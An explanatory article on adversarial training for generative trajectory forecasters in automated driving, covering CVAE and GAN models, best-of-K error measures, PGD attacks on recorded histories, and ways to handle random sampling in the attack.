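# Adversarial training for generative trajectory prediction models

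## What is a generative trajectory forecaster, and how can an altered history mislead it?

Trajectory prediction estimates where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds from where they have just been. An automated vehicle needs these estimates to decide whether to brake, yield or carry on. A generative trajectory forecaster is a neural network that produces several possible futures from the same past. Small changes to that past can make all of the predicted futures inaccurate. Adversarial training, a method from image classification, is one remedy. While the network trains, an algorithm searches for the small changes that harm the forecast most, and the network learns to forecast correctly despite them. The central experiments applying adversarial training to generative forecasters date from 2022 and 2023.

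Suppose a car is approaching a junction, and the automated vehicle behind it records its position twice a second. The last two seconds give four points on a map. These points, together with those of nearby road users, are the history, X. From X, the forecaster generates, say, five paths of twelve points each, covering the next six seconds. Two paths turn left, two go straight on at different speeds, and one slows to a halt. The path the car actually takes is the true future, Y. The main experiments ran on nuScenes, a public data set of 1,000 driving scenes whose standard format is two seconds of history and six seconds of future.

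### Why forecasters sample

Four points do not determine what a driver will do. If half the cars in the training data turned left from this spot and half turned right, a forecaster with a single output, trained to minimise squared distance from the recorded future, does best by predicting a path midway between the two, where no car went. In *Social GAN*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) criticised earlier pedestrian forecasters for tending to learn such average behaviour.

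To predict different futures from the same X, the network takes a second input, a random vector Z called the latent variable, which is drawn anew for each prediction. The same X and Z always give the same future. *AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) interprets Z as the road user's hidden intent, such as turning left or right. There are two common ways to train the network to use Z.

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) learns a distribution for Z. An encoder f first compresses the history into a vector C = f(X), the context encoding. From C, a small network computes the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution over Z. This is the prior, p(Z|X): it describes which intents are plausible given the past alone. A decoder then takes C and one draw of Z and outputs a future. The probability that the model gives to a future Y is an average over every possible Z:

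$$p(Y|X) = \int p(Y|X,Z)\, p(Z|X)\, dZ$$

Ideally, training would raise this probability for the futures that the data set records. Nobody can compute the integral exactly when the decoder is a neural network, so the CVAE adds one more component, the approximate posterior q(Z|X,Y). This network receives the recorded future as well as the history, and outputs a Gaussian over the values of Z that would account for that future. It serves only in training, because at test time the future has not happened yet. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, write the whole loss as

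$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(Y|X,Z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z|X,Y)\,\|\,p(Z|X)\big) + \min_k \|\hat{Y}^{(k)} - Y\|^2$$

The expectation at the front is a reconstruction term, which penalises the distance between the recorded future and the future decoded from a Z drawn from the posterior. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) pulls the posterior towards the prior, so that when Z has to come from the prior, its values resemble those the decoder was trained on. Together these two terms give a computable upper bound on the negative log-probability of the recorded future. The last term encourages diversity by penalising only the most accurate of K generated futures, so the others can cover different manoeuvres.

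AgentFormer is the CVAE in the experiments that follow. It is a transformer, a network that relates every element of a sequence to every other. Its sequence contains each road user at each time step, so one car's position a second ago can directly affect the forecast for another car. After training the CVAE, Yuan and colleagues freeze it and train a separate sampler, which maps the history to K latent vectors that are plausible but spread apart. At test time this sampler replaces the random draws from the prior that a standard CVAE uses.

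A conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) does without a prior that depends on the history. Its generator G takes the history and a Z drawn from a standard normal distribution, the same for every scene, and outputs a future. A second network, the discriminator D, takes a history and a future and outputs the probability that the future is a recorded one. The two train against each other:

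$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}[\log D(Y|X)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(X,Z)|X))]$$

The discriminator's updates make it better at telling real futures from generated ones, and the generator's updates make that harder. Social-GAN, the cGAN in the later experiments, adds the same closest-of-K penalty as above, because Gupta and colleagues found that without it the forecasts hardly changed when Z did. They designed the model for pedestrians, with 3.2 seconds of history and up to 4.8 seconds of future. On the car data of nuScenes, it forecasts poorly even without an attack, with an average error of 4.80 metres compared with AgentFormer's 1.86 in the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

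### How to score several futures at once

Those averages are values of the average displacement error (ADE), the distance between forecast and true position averaged over all time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step only. With K forecasts per scene, the usual practice is best-of-K scoring, which counts only the closest:

$$\mathrm{ADE}_K = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat{y}_t^{(k)} - y_t\| \qquad \mathrm{FDE}_K = \min_k \|\hat{y}_T^{(k)} - y_T\|$$

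(The AgentFormer paper prints these norms squared, but its results are in metres, which fits the unsquared distance.) Here is an invented scene with three time steps and three forecasts for a car that drove straight on. All distances are in metres.

| Forecast | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 | Error at step 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight on, too fast | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
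| B: swerves left | 0.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| C: straight on, then brakes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The best-of-3 ADE is 1.5 metres, from forecast C, and the best-of-3 FDE is 3.0 metres, from forecast A. The two scores can come from different forecasts because each minimum is calculated separately.

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines two other recurring measures. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the final error exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2 metres, for example, even the best forecast in the scene above is a miss. The off-road rate concerns forecasts with at least one point off the road. Forecast B would be one of these if the road ended less than 9 metres to the left.

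Best-of-K is a generous measure of a forecaster's accuracy, because a vehicle on the road has to plan without knowing which of its forecasts is closest to the truth. The score also improves with more samples. AgentFormer's ADE on nuScenes falls from 1.86 metres with five samples to 1.45 with ten. But the same measure makes it harder for an attack to raise the error, since an attack that worsens four of five forecasts leaves the score unchanged if the fifth was already the closest. So when the best-of-5 error on altered histories (the robust error) is far above the error on unaltered ones (the clean error), the whole set of samples has moved away from the truth.

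### How half a metre becomes a lane change

Small alterations to a car's recorded history can cause large forecast errors. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, so that its four recorded positions lie 5 metres apart on a line. Moving the third point half a metre to the right and the fourth half a metre to the left turns the last segment about 11 degrees to the left. Extending that segment for six seconds would put the car about 12 metres off its line, or roughly three lanes over. Trained forecasters use subtler methods, but they also have to infer speed and heading from a few widely spaced points and project them over a period three times as long as the history.

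A more sophisticated forecaster is not necessarily harder to mislead. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) attacked three forecasters on three data sets. One of them, FQA, relies mainly on the last two positions, much like the caricature above. Trajectron++, a richer model, was more accurate than FQA on unaltered histories, but on two of the data sets it had a higher error under attack. The researchers' explanation is that Trajectron++ derives extra features, such as velocity, from every point in the history, so an attacker can influence the forecast through any of them.

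Later work adopted that paper's threat model. An attacker computes in advance a path that stays close to an ordinary one but maximises the forecast error, then drives it near the automated vehicle. In one case, the attacking car travels alongside in its own lane, never more than half a metre from its original path. The forecast, which had drifted 0.18 metres sideways on average, now drifts 1.27 metres to the left and crosses the automated vehicle's path, as if the car were about to change lanes. Under the open-source planning logic of the Baidu Apollo driving system, the vehicle would brake at 12 metres per second squared, beyond the software's limit for normal driving. On a motorway, braking that hard could cause a rear-end collision. The team also reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

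With an alteration of up to 1 metre, ADE rose by 167% on average over all the forecasters and data sets. Each forecaster was scored on a single answer (for Trajectron++, the most probable of several), not on the best of K. Cao and colleagues did use best-of-K scoring, and the increase in error was no smaller. The best-of-5 ADE of an AgentFormer with ordinary training rose from 1.86 metres to 5.09 when the alteration could reach 0.5 metres, and to 8.57 at 1 metre.

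The perturbation bound, ε, is the limit on the alteration. Zhang and colleagues set it at 1 metre by default because lanes in their data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres. A car in the middle of its lane has 1 metre to spare on either side, so an alteration within the bound keeps it in the lane.

They also assume, for their main attack, that the attacker knows every parameter of the forecaster, which few real attackers would. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), by an overlapping team, justifies the same assumption by Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Zhang's team also found that, on one data set, the attack did about as much harm when the attacker could only query the forecaster and see its outputs. In a test on 75 scenes, an attacker who had to forecast how the surrounding traffic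 would move still caused 95% of the error that perfect knowledge allowed.

### Where the model departs from a real road

Zhang and colleagues did more than limit distance. They measured the mean and standard deviation of speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration in each data set, and shrank any alteration that took a path more than three standard deviations from the mean. The 2022 work on adversarial training dropped these limits. It keeps only the bound on distance, and applies it to each coordinate separately:

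$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where δ is the perturbation, the list of shifts that the attacker adds to the history. The simplification makes the mathematics easy and the attack much stronger. With Zhang's physical limits in force, a 1-metre attack on the ordinary AgentFormer raised its ADE to 3.34 metres, where the unlimited attack reached 8.57. A per-coordinate bound is also looser than it sounds. A point can move 1 metre along both axes at once, which is 1.41 metres on the diagonal, and on a road that runs at an angle to the axes this can be enough to leave the lane. And taken literally, the formula lets δ move every road user in the scene, although the story behind it has one hostile driver.

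Even the limited attack produces some paths that no car could drive. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues found that 9 to 14% of the attack's paths, depending on the forecaster, bent more sharply than a car can steer. They blame limits taken from data set statistics, and point out that nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, twice what a top sports car manages. That example is a little unfair, since the limit Zhang's team lists for forward acceleration in nuScenes is 2.55 metres per second squared, but the complaint about curvature is still valid.

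When *AdvDO* repeated Zhang's attack with limits corrected to keep the paths drivable, the attack barely worked, raising AgentFormer's ADE only from 1.83 metres to 1.88. *AdvDO*'s own attack, which adjusts the acceleration and steering of a simulated car instead of shifting points on a map, raised the ADE to 3.39 metres while keeping every path drivable. Some of that difference may come from a looser limit on distance, which *AdvDO* enforces through a penalty and not a hard cut-off. Still, drivable paths that mislead the forecaster clearly exist, and the corrected version of Zhang's attack was poor at finding them. When *AdvDO*'s attack had to leave the car's current position and motion unchanged, the ADE fell from 3.39 metres to 2.23, so much of the harm comes through the most recent moment of the history.

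The scoring is also idealised, because it compares the forecast with the future that the original car drove, although the altered history describes a car that drove differently. This mismatch hardly matters for an alteration of 20 centimetres. At 1 metre, some of the measured error may be a reasonable response to a changed manoeuvre, and *AdvDO* gives this as a reason to keep alterations small.

The idealised attack is therefore a pessimistic model of a hostile driver. The idealised set includes every drivable alteration within the bound, so its true worst case is at least as severe as the worst drivable one. But no algorithm is guaranteed to find that true worst case.

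### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on recorded histories. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst history within the bound:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{total}(X + \delta,\, Y)$$

Here θ and φ are the forecaster's weights. The inner maximisation fixes the weights and searches for the most harmful perturbation δ. The outer minimisation then fixes δ and updates the weights. The two alternate at every training step because a perturbation that was harmful under earlier weights may be harmless under the current ones.

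The usual tool for the inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). In spite of its name, here it climbs:

1. Start from a random δ inside the bound.
2. Run the forecaster on X + δ and compute the loss against the true future Y.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the direction in which to move each coordinate of each point so that the loss rises.
4. Take a small step of size α that way: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ loss).
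5. Project back inside the bound by clipping every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε, then return to step 2.

If ε is 0.5 metres and a step takes some coordinate from 0.4 to 0.6, the projection sets it back to 0.5. Instead of clipping, Zhang's team multiplied the whole perturbation by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that satisfied all their physical limits, and they ran up to 100 rounds. Cao and colleagues ran 20 rounds to test a finished forecaster, since the error had stopped rising by then, but only 2 rounds during training. Each round requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so even 2 rounds roughly triple the work of a training step.

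PGD finds more harmful perturbations when the gradient is more informative. Naive adversarial training uses the formula above with the forecaster's ordinary loss, including the random draws of Z. It works poorly on generative forecasters because these draws obscure the gradient.

The word "adversarial" has two senses here, both involving a min-max formula. In a GAN, the opponent is a second network, the discriminator, which judges the generator's output. The recorded histories are left unchanged, and the aim is to generate realistic futures. In adversarial training, the opponent is a perturbation of the input, and the aim is a forecast that stays accurate despite it. This doesn't require a second network. Social-GAN as published uses an adversarial loss but not adversarial training, while AgentFormer has no discriminator but can still be trained adversarially. The GAN's loss gives no visible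 protection against altered histories. With ordinary training, Social-GAN's best-of-5 ADE rose from 4.80 metres to 10.52 under a half-metre attack, and to 20.15 under a 1-metre attack.

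## How should the attack used in training handle random sampling?

The inner maximisation needs a single number to raise, but a generative forecaster outputs several futures at once. An obvious candidate is the best-of-K error, since testers will later judge the forecaster by that score. Cao and colleagues write this naive attack as

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{k}\; \|\hat{Y}^{(k)}(X+\delta) - Y\|^2$$

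where each of the K futures comes from its own random draw of Z. Naive adversarial training maximises the forecaster's whole loss, which adds the reconstruction and KL terms to this minimum. Both versions involve fresh random draws every time the attack computes a gradient.

The direction of the gradient then depends on which future is sampled. If that future ends up to the left of the true path, the gradient pushes the forecast further left, because this increases that future's error. A future on the right has the opposite effect. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full-sized step in either case, and the next sample may reverse it.

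Taking the minimum error over K draws would cause trouble even if the attack used the same draws for the whole search, because only the closest future contributes to the gradient. Suppose the closest future runs 0.9 metres to the left of the true path and the next closest runs 1 metre to the right. The gradient pushes the whole set to the left. After a shift of 0.2 metres, the left-hand future is 1.1 metres away and the right-hand one is 0.8 metres away, so the right-hand one is now the closest and the gradient pushes the set back to the right. The search can go back and forth around an error of 0.95 metres, even if a shift of several metres in one direction would have put every future far from the truth.

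### The deterministic attack

Cao and colleagues avoid both problems by computing the attack from a single future that involves no randomness. For a CVAE, their deterministic attack works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the altered history into a context encoding, C = f(X + δ).
2. From C, the prior network computes a mean and a standard deviation for the latent variable, as usual. The attack sets Z to the mean and ignores the standard deviation.
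3. The decoder produces one future from C and this Z.
4. The attack computes the squared distance between that future and the true one, and the gradient of this distance with respect to δ.
5. It takes one PGD step with this gradient and returns to step 1.

As a formula, with μ for the prior mean:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|\hat{Y}(X+\delta,\, \hat{Z}) - Y\|^2, \qquad \hat{Z} = \mu(X+\delta)$$

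The mean depends on the altered history, so it changes at every step. A perturbation can affect the forecast both by changing the context encoding that the decoder receives and by changing which intent is most plausible under the prior network, for example from going straight to turning left. An attack that computed the mean once, on the clean history, would find only perturbations that work through the context encoding.

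During training, the attack takes two such steps for each batch of scenes. The forecaster then trains on the altered histories with its ordinary loss, which includes random draws. Only the attack is deterministic, so the forecaster can still learn to produce different futures from the same history.

In a cGAN, the mean of Z is the zero vector in every scene, so the attack doesn't need to recompute it, and the perturbation acts only through the encoding. Zero is the most probable single value of Z but not a typical one. If Z has 16 components, for example, a random draw has a length of about 4 and almost never falls near zero. The generator has therefore had little training around the point where the attack computes its gradients. The same is true of a CVAE if one measures distance from the mean in standard deviations.

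### A toy example of noisy gradients

The following example is an invention for illustration and does not model any real forecaster. The history is a single number x, and the forecast is ax + bz, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The true future is y. Without noise, the forecast misses the truth by the clean residual r = ax − y = 0.5 metres, and the noise has a scale of b = 2 metres. If the attacker shifts x by δ, the squared error and its gradient at δ = 0 are

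$$L(\delta) = (r + a\delta + bz)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\delta}\Big|_{\delta=0} = 2a(r + bz)$$

The gradient averaged over all possible draws is 2ar. If a is positive, the attacker should therefore increase x, which moves the forecast further from the truth. But the gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign whenever r + bz is negative, which happens when z is below −0.25, or about 40% of the time.

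Averaging the gradient over n draws reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the probability of a wrong sign becomes Φ(−r√n/b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is still about 16% with 16 draws, and reducing it to 1% takes almost 90 draws. Setting z = 0 gives a gradient of exactly 2ar, so the sign is never wrong.

| How the attack computes the gradient | Share of steps in the wrong direction |
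|---|---|
| Closest of 5 draws | 47% |
| One draw | 40% |
| Average of 5 draws | 29% |
| Average of 16 draws | 16% |
| z fixed at 0 | 0% |

Best-of-K does worse than a single draw because it selects the forecast nearest to the truth, and a forecast with a very small error is almost as likely to lie on one side of the truth as on the other. With five draws, the attack picks the wrong direction about half the time. Averaging the same five errors instead of taking their minimum would make it wrong much less often, without extra computation.

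Errors like these are serious when the search has only two steps. Suppose a = 1, the bound is 0.5 metres, and the search starts at δ = 0 and moves 0.25 metres per step. With one fresh draw per step, the search reaches the harmful end of the range, δ = 0.5, in only 39% of cases. In 43% it returns to where it started. In the remaining 18% it ends at δ = −0.5, where the noise-free forecast is exactly right, so the forecaster trains on a history that is easier than the original.

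### What the mean leaves out

The toy example flatters the deterministic attack, because the history affects only the centre of the forecasts and not their spread. Now let the noise grow with x, so that the forecast is ax + bxz. The average squared error and its gradient become

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = (ax - y)^2 + b^2x^2, \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{dx} = 2a(ax - y) + 2b^2x$$

With z fixed at zero, the attack uses only the first term. It leaves out the second term, 2b²x, which is the increase in error from spreading the forecasts further apart. With a = 1, b = 2, x = 1 and the same residual of 0.5, the first term is 1 and the second is 8. The attack still moves in the right direction, but it accounts for only one ninth of the total effect.

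If the residual is −0.5 instead, the first term is −1 and the full gradient is +7. The deterministic attack moves the wrong way every time, while a gradient from a single random draw has the right sign about 71% of the time.

In a real CVAE, the standard deviation of the latent variable depends on the history, so a wobble in a car's path could widen the predicted distribution over the driver's intent as well as shift it away from the truth. The deterministic attack cannot search for wobbles that widen the distribution, because the standard deviation drops out at step 2. Missing them may matter little under best-of-K scoring, since a wider spread sometimes lowers the error by placing one predicted future near the truth.

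Cao and colleagues also use the deterministic path to test trained forecasters. Their half-metre attack nearly tripled the best-of-5 error of an ordinary AgentFormer, so a perturbation computed for one future, at the mean, evidently carries over to all five. An attack that also manipulated the spread might do more damage, but this result doesn't show how much more.

### Attacks on part of the network

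Cao and colleagues compare the deterministic attack with two others that also avoid sampling. Each targets an intermediate quantity inside the forecaster instead of the forecast.

The latent attack looks for the perturbation that most changes the CVAE's approximate posterior:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z|X,Y)\,\|\,q(Z|X+\delta,Y)\big)$$

Both distributions are Gaussian, so the divergence can be computed from their means and standard deviations without sampling. If the standard deviations are equal, it is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. However, the model uses the posterior only in training, so a perturbation could distort it badly and still have little effect on the prior. A cGAN has no posterior, so this attack does not apply to it.

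The context attack instead maximises the distance between the clean and the altered context encoding:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \|f(X) - f(X+\delta)\|$$

This formula does not include the true future. In the first toy example with a = 1, take the encoding to be ax. Shifts of +0.5 and −0.5 metres change the encoding by the same amount, so the context attack scores them equally, although the first doubles the noise-free error to 1 metre and the second removes it. In a real network, the attack can also use the entire permitted perturbation to change the encoding in ways that do not affect the decoder's output.

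Both alternatives need a random starting point because the clean and altered quantities are identical at δ = 0, which puts the KL divergence and the context distance at their minimum. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero there, and that of an ordinary Euclidean norm is undefined. The deterministic attack has a usable gradient from the start unless the forecast at the mean is already perfect.

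When Cao and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained forecaster with all three methods, the deterministic attack did the most damage. They say this is because it covers the whole network, from the history to the forecast, and directly maximises the error.

### How much the choice of attack matters in training

An attack that is stronger against a finished network is not necessarily better for training, so Cao and colleagues also trained forecasters against each attack. To save computing time, they used mini-AgentFormer, a reduced AgentFormer with one transformer layer instead of two and no map of the road. The table gives its robust ADE in metres, best of five, before they added any regularisers.

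| Attack used in training | Robust ADE, ε = 0.5 m | Robust ADE, ε = 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Naive | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| Latent | 4.10 | 4.71 |
| Context | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Deterministic | 3.88 | 4.35 |

With a bound of 1 metre, naive adversarial training lowered the error by 20% compared with ordinary training, and training with the deterministic attack lowered it by 62%, a difference of 4.85 metres. Training with the latent or context attack was nearly as good. The context attack was the less effective of the two at this bound, and it lowered the error by 4.42 metres more than the naive attack did. With a bound of half a metre, the latent attack was the less effective one. It lowered the error by 1.34 metres more than the naive attack, compared with 1.56 metres for the deterministic attack.

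So most of the gain comes from having some deterministic path, and the choice of path matters much less. The remaining differences, between 0.06 and 0.43 metres, are hard to interpret because the table reports single values without error bars, and because the test attack is itself deterministic, which may favour the forecaster trained against it.

The context attack does surprisingly well without using the true future. A plausible explanation is that training needs perturbations that reliably disturb the forecaster, even if they aren't always the worst ones. A search that returns to its starting point in two cases out of five, as in the toy example, would provide too few of them.

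However, the three successful attacks also don't take a minimum over K futures. The naive attack has both random draws and, in its diversity term, a minimum that switches from one future to another. Because the alternatives remove both, the comparison can't show how much of the damage comes from each. Training a forecaster against the average error of K random futures would separate the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include this test.

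A network trained against a weak attack can remain vulnerable to stronger ones, as an example from image classification shows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, so an attack has no ordinary gradient to follow. The defence's designers had built a special attack for this discrete input and trained a network against it. The network classified 80% of altered images correctly under that attack, but only 30% under a stronger one. A network with standard adversarial training and no thermometer encoding classified 47% correctly. Athalye and colleagues attribute the result to training against a comparatively weak attack, which left the network unable to adapt to a better one.

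### Are the gradients "obfuscated"?

Cao and colleagues say that random sampling "obfuscates" the gradients, and they cite Athalye and colleagues when they discuss adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues use the term for a kind of gradient masking in which a defence's design necessarily leaves an attacker without useful gradients. Seven of the nine image defences they examined depended on this, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the three types they describe is stochastic gradients, where a single random draw gives a poor estimate of the true gradient.

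A generative forecaster fits this category only loosely, because its latent variable is meant to represent different intents, not to defend against attacks. Sampling makes the gradient noisy, but an attacker with enough computing time can still recover the information in it. In the toy example, the gradient from a single draw is right on average, and even the best-of-K gradient points in the right direction slightly more often than the wrong one.

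The standard way to do so is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L]$$

Athalye and colleagues used it against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons. The defence's designers had tested it only with single-step attacks, which are ineffective when the gradient comes from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws per step and fixed some numerically unstable gradients. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero at the usual perturbation bound.

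Fixing the randomness also has a precedent. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) tested randomised image classifiers against plain PGD, EOT over ten draws, and a "fixed randomness" attack that disables the random components before proceeding as usual. The deterministic attack applies the same idea to a latent variable.

But fixed randomness can also make an attack too specific. Another defence that Athalye and colleagues studied randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers attacked it by optimising over a small set of fixed patterns, and the classifier still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that these perturbations overfitted to the chosen patterns, and when they averaged over the full range of patterns instead, accuracy fell to zero. A perturbation that misleads a forecaster only near the mean of Z would have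 the same weakness, although the large best-of-5 errors above suggest that this does not usually happen.

It takes an experiment to tell whether noise is the problem in a given network. EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against the image classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which also uses randomness when it makes predictions. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack. But they say the list may not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs cannot serve as a conclusive test. A more direct check for a forecaster is to attack the same trained network with one draw, with many draws and with the mean, and compare the errors.

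### Averaging as an alternative

An earlier study applied averaging to probabilistic forecasts. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues attacked networks that predict share prices and electricity consumption in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020). Such a network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next value, samples from it, feeds the sample back in as input and repeats the process. The attacker wants to shift the average of some quantity, such as the return on a share after ten days, but has to estimate the gradient of that average from randomly sampled sequences.

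Two methods let an attacker estimate gradients through random sampling. The score-function estimator weights the gradient of each sequence's log-probability by that sequence's outcome. It doesn't use the derivative of the outcome, so its estimates vary widely from one set of draws to another. The reparameterisation trick writes every draw as a mean plus a standard deviation times a noise term η. Because η doesn't depend on the input, the attacker can hold it fixed and differentiate the outcome directly. In a comparison of the two methods at one perturbation size, the attack with reparameterisation changed the network's buy or sell decision in 16% more cases.

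A CVAE allows the same construction, with Z = μ(X + δ) + σ(X + δ)·η. An averaged attack on a trajectory forecaster would then be

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\|\hat{Y}\big(X+\delta,\; \mu(X+\delta) + \sigma(X+\delta)\,\eta_l\big) - Y\big\|^2$$

The deterministic attack is the special case with a single term and η = 0. When η is random, the gradient also passes through the standard deviation σ, so the averaged attack includes the effect of spread, which the deterministic attack omits. For a cGAN, the draws do not depend on the history, so averaging requires no reparameterisation.

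The number of draws the attack would need is uncertain. Dang-Nhu and colleagues used 50 per step and 1,000 steps, and observed a trade-off between fast progress and a good final result. Attacking one share-price model on a full set of test data took about 24 hours on a single graphics card. Attacks in image studies have worked with fewer draws. *Hierarchical Random Switching* found no significant gain beyond ten, while *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) took the average of 40 draws for one defence with random masks.

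The right number of draws per step may also depend on the perturbation bound. In *DRIFT* (2025) experiments on a randomised image defence, increasing the draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy under attack by about 6 percentage points at the smallest bound and about 19 at the larger ones. If trajectory forecasters behave similarly, a 1-metre attack would need more draws than a half-metre one.

Averaging also has a limit, because an attacker optimises a perturbation for one set of random draws and the network predicts with another. Däubener and Fischer (2022) make this point in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*. For a classifier with linear scores, they prove that the perturbation needed to change the answer is proportional to 1/cos α, where α is the angle between the attack's direction and the best direction for the second set of draws. At 60 degrees, the attacker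 needs a perturbation twice as large as at zero degrees. More draws during the attack reduce the angle but don't eliminate it, because the draws at prediction time are still random. The theorem does not carry over directly to a forecaster that reports its samples separately, but the deterministic attack has a similar mismatch because it optimises for the mean of Z while the test uses other values.

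The strongest argument for using the mean in training is that it takes less computation. An attack with two steps and 16 draws per step decodes 32 futures for every scene in every batch, while the deterministic attack decodes two. Both need the same amount of encoding, because all the draws at a given step share one context encoding. Drawing the noise in opposite pairs, η and −η, could reduce the computation. A single pair cancels the noise exactly in the first toy example, but would cancel it only partly with a real decoder, which is not linear.

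Cao and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps in training. One step produced a worse forecaster, but all the larger numbers they tried gave similar robust and clean errors, so they settled on two. They attribute this to an adaptive step size, which lets even a short search use the full perturbation bound. A reliable gradient probably helps too. In the toy example, a search with one draw per step initially moves forward 60% of the time and back 40%, so it advances a fifth of a full step on average and would need about five times as many steps to get as far as a search using the mean.

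*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on testing forecasters, defines the attacker's objective as the mean displacement error over all K sampled futures, with no minimum and no fixed latent variable. The attack is used on a forecaster that has already been trained, where the computation needed for extra samples matters much less than it does during training.

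## Why can adversarial training make a model ignore the history, and what prevents it?

Cao and colleagues argue that, even with a reliable attack, the outer minimisation may lead a generative forecaster to ignore the altered histories and rely on the latent variable alone. It would then predict realistic paths that have little to do with the car in question. To prevent this, they add two terms to the training loss. These terms lower the error, but there is little direct evidence that forecasters fail this way without them.

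### The proposed mechanism

The attack recomputes its perturbation at every training step, so the altered histories keep changing as the forecaster learns. The bound limits the size of each perturbation δ, but the ordinary loss does not limit how far the context encoding, C = f(X + δ), moves in response. If C moves far, and differently at each step, the decoder can learn little about the future from it.

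During training, a CVAE samples Z from the approximate posterior, which takes the recorded future as input. The decoder can therefore reconstruct that future from Z without using the condition C, although this increases the KL term. At test time, Z no longer contains information about the recorded future. In the extreme case, the network has learned p(Y|Z) instead of p(Y|X,Z), which Cao and colleagues describe as degeneration from a CVAE to a VAE, a variational autoencoder without a condition.

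### What the Lipschitz lemma proves

The claim that C can move without limit rests on a short lemma about the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$L = \sup \frac{\|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

The lemma concerns encoders whose Lipschitz constant has no bound during training. For any input X and any number η, however large, there is a pair (δ, f) such that

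$$\|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\| \ge \eta$$

For example, if an encoder multiplies a single number by w, shifting that number by 0.5 changes the encoding by 0.5w, and w can be arbitrarily large.

The lemma shows that some encoder magnifies a small perturbation enormously, but not that the encoders training usually produces do so. Cao and colleagues derive it by assuming that if the ratio of output change to input change is unbounded, the output change is too. This doesn't follow for a fixed function. For example, √|x| has an infinite Lipschitz constant, yet shifting x by 0.5 never changes the output by more than 0.71. The lemma is still true, but only because it lets us choose the encoder as well as the perturbation.

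C can also change a lot without losing information. Suppose the encoder multiplies everything by w, and two cars have histories 10 metres apart. Their encodings are 10w apart, and a half-metre perturbation moves each of them by 0.5w, so the cars are as easy to tell apart with w = 1,000 as with w = 1. C becomes uninformative only if the encoder magnifies the perturbation more than the real differences between histories. This may well happen in a deep network, but an experiment is needed to show it.

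### The experiment with handwritten digits

Cao and colleagues ran their experiment on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into quadrants, gave a CVAE the top-left quadrant as the condition X, and trained it to generate the other three as the output Y. Similar tasks go back to *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015). Cao and colleagues trained one model on clean quadrants and others on quadrants with either salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, or adversarial noise, which an attack recomputed during training.

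One experiment tested whether each model used its condition by holding Z fixed and changing the quadrant. The model trained on clean data generated different digits, but the one trained with adversarial noise generated the same digit for every quadrant and changed it only when Z changed.

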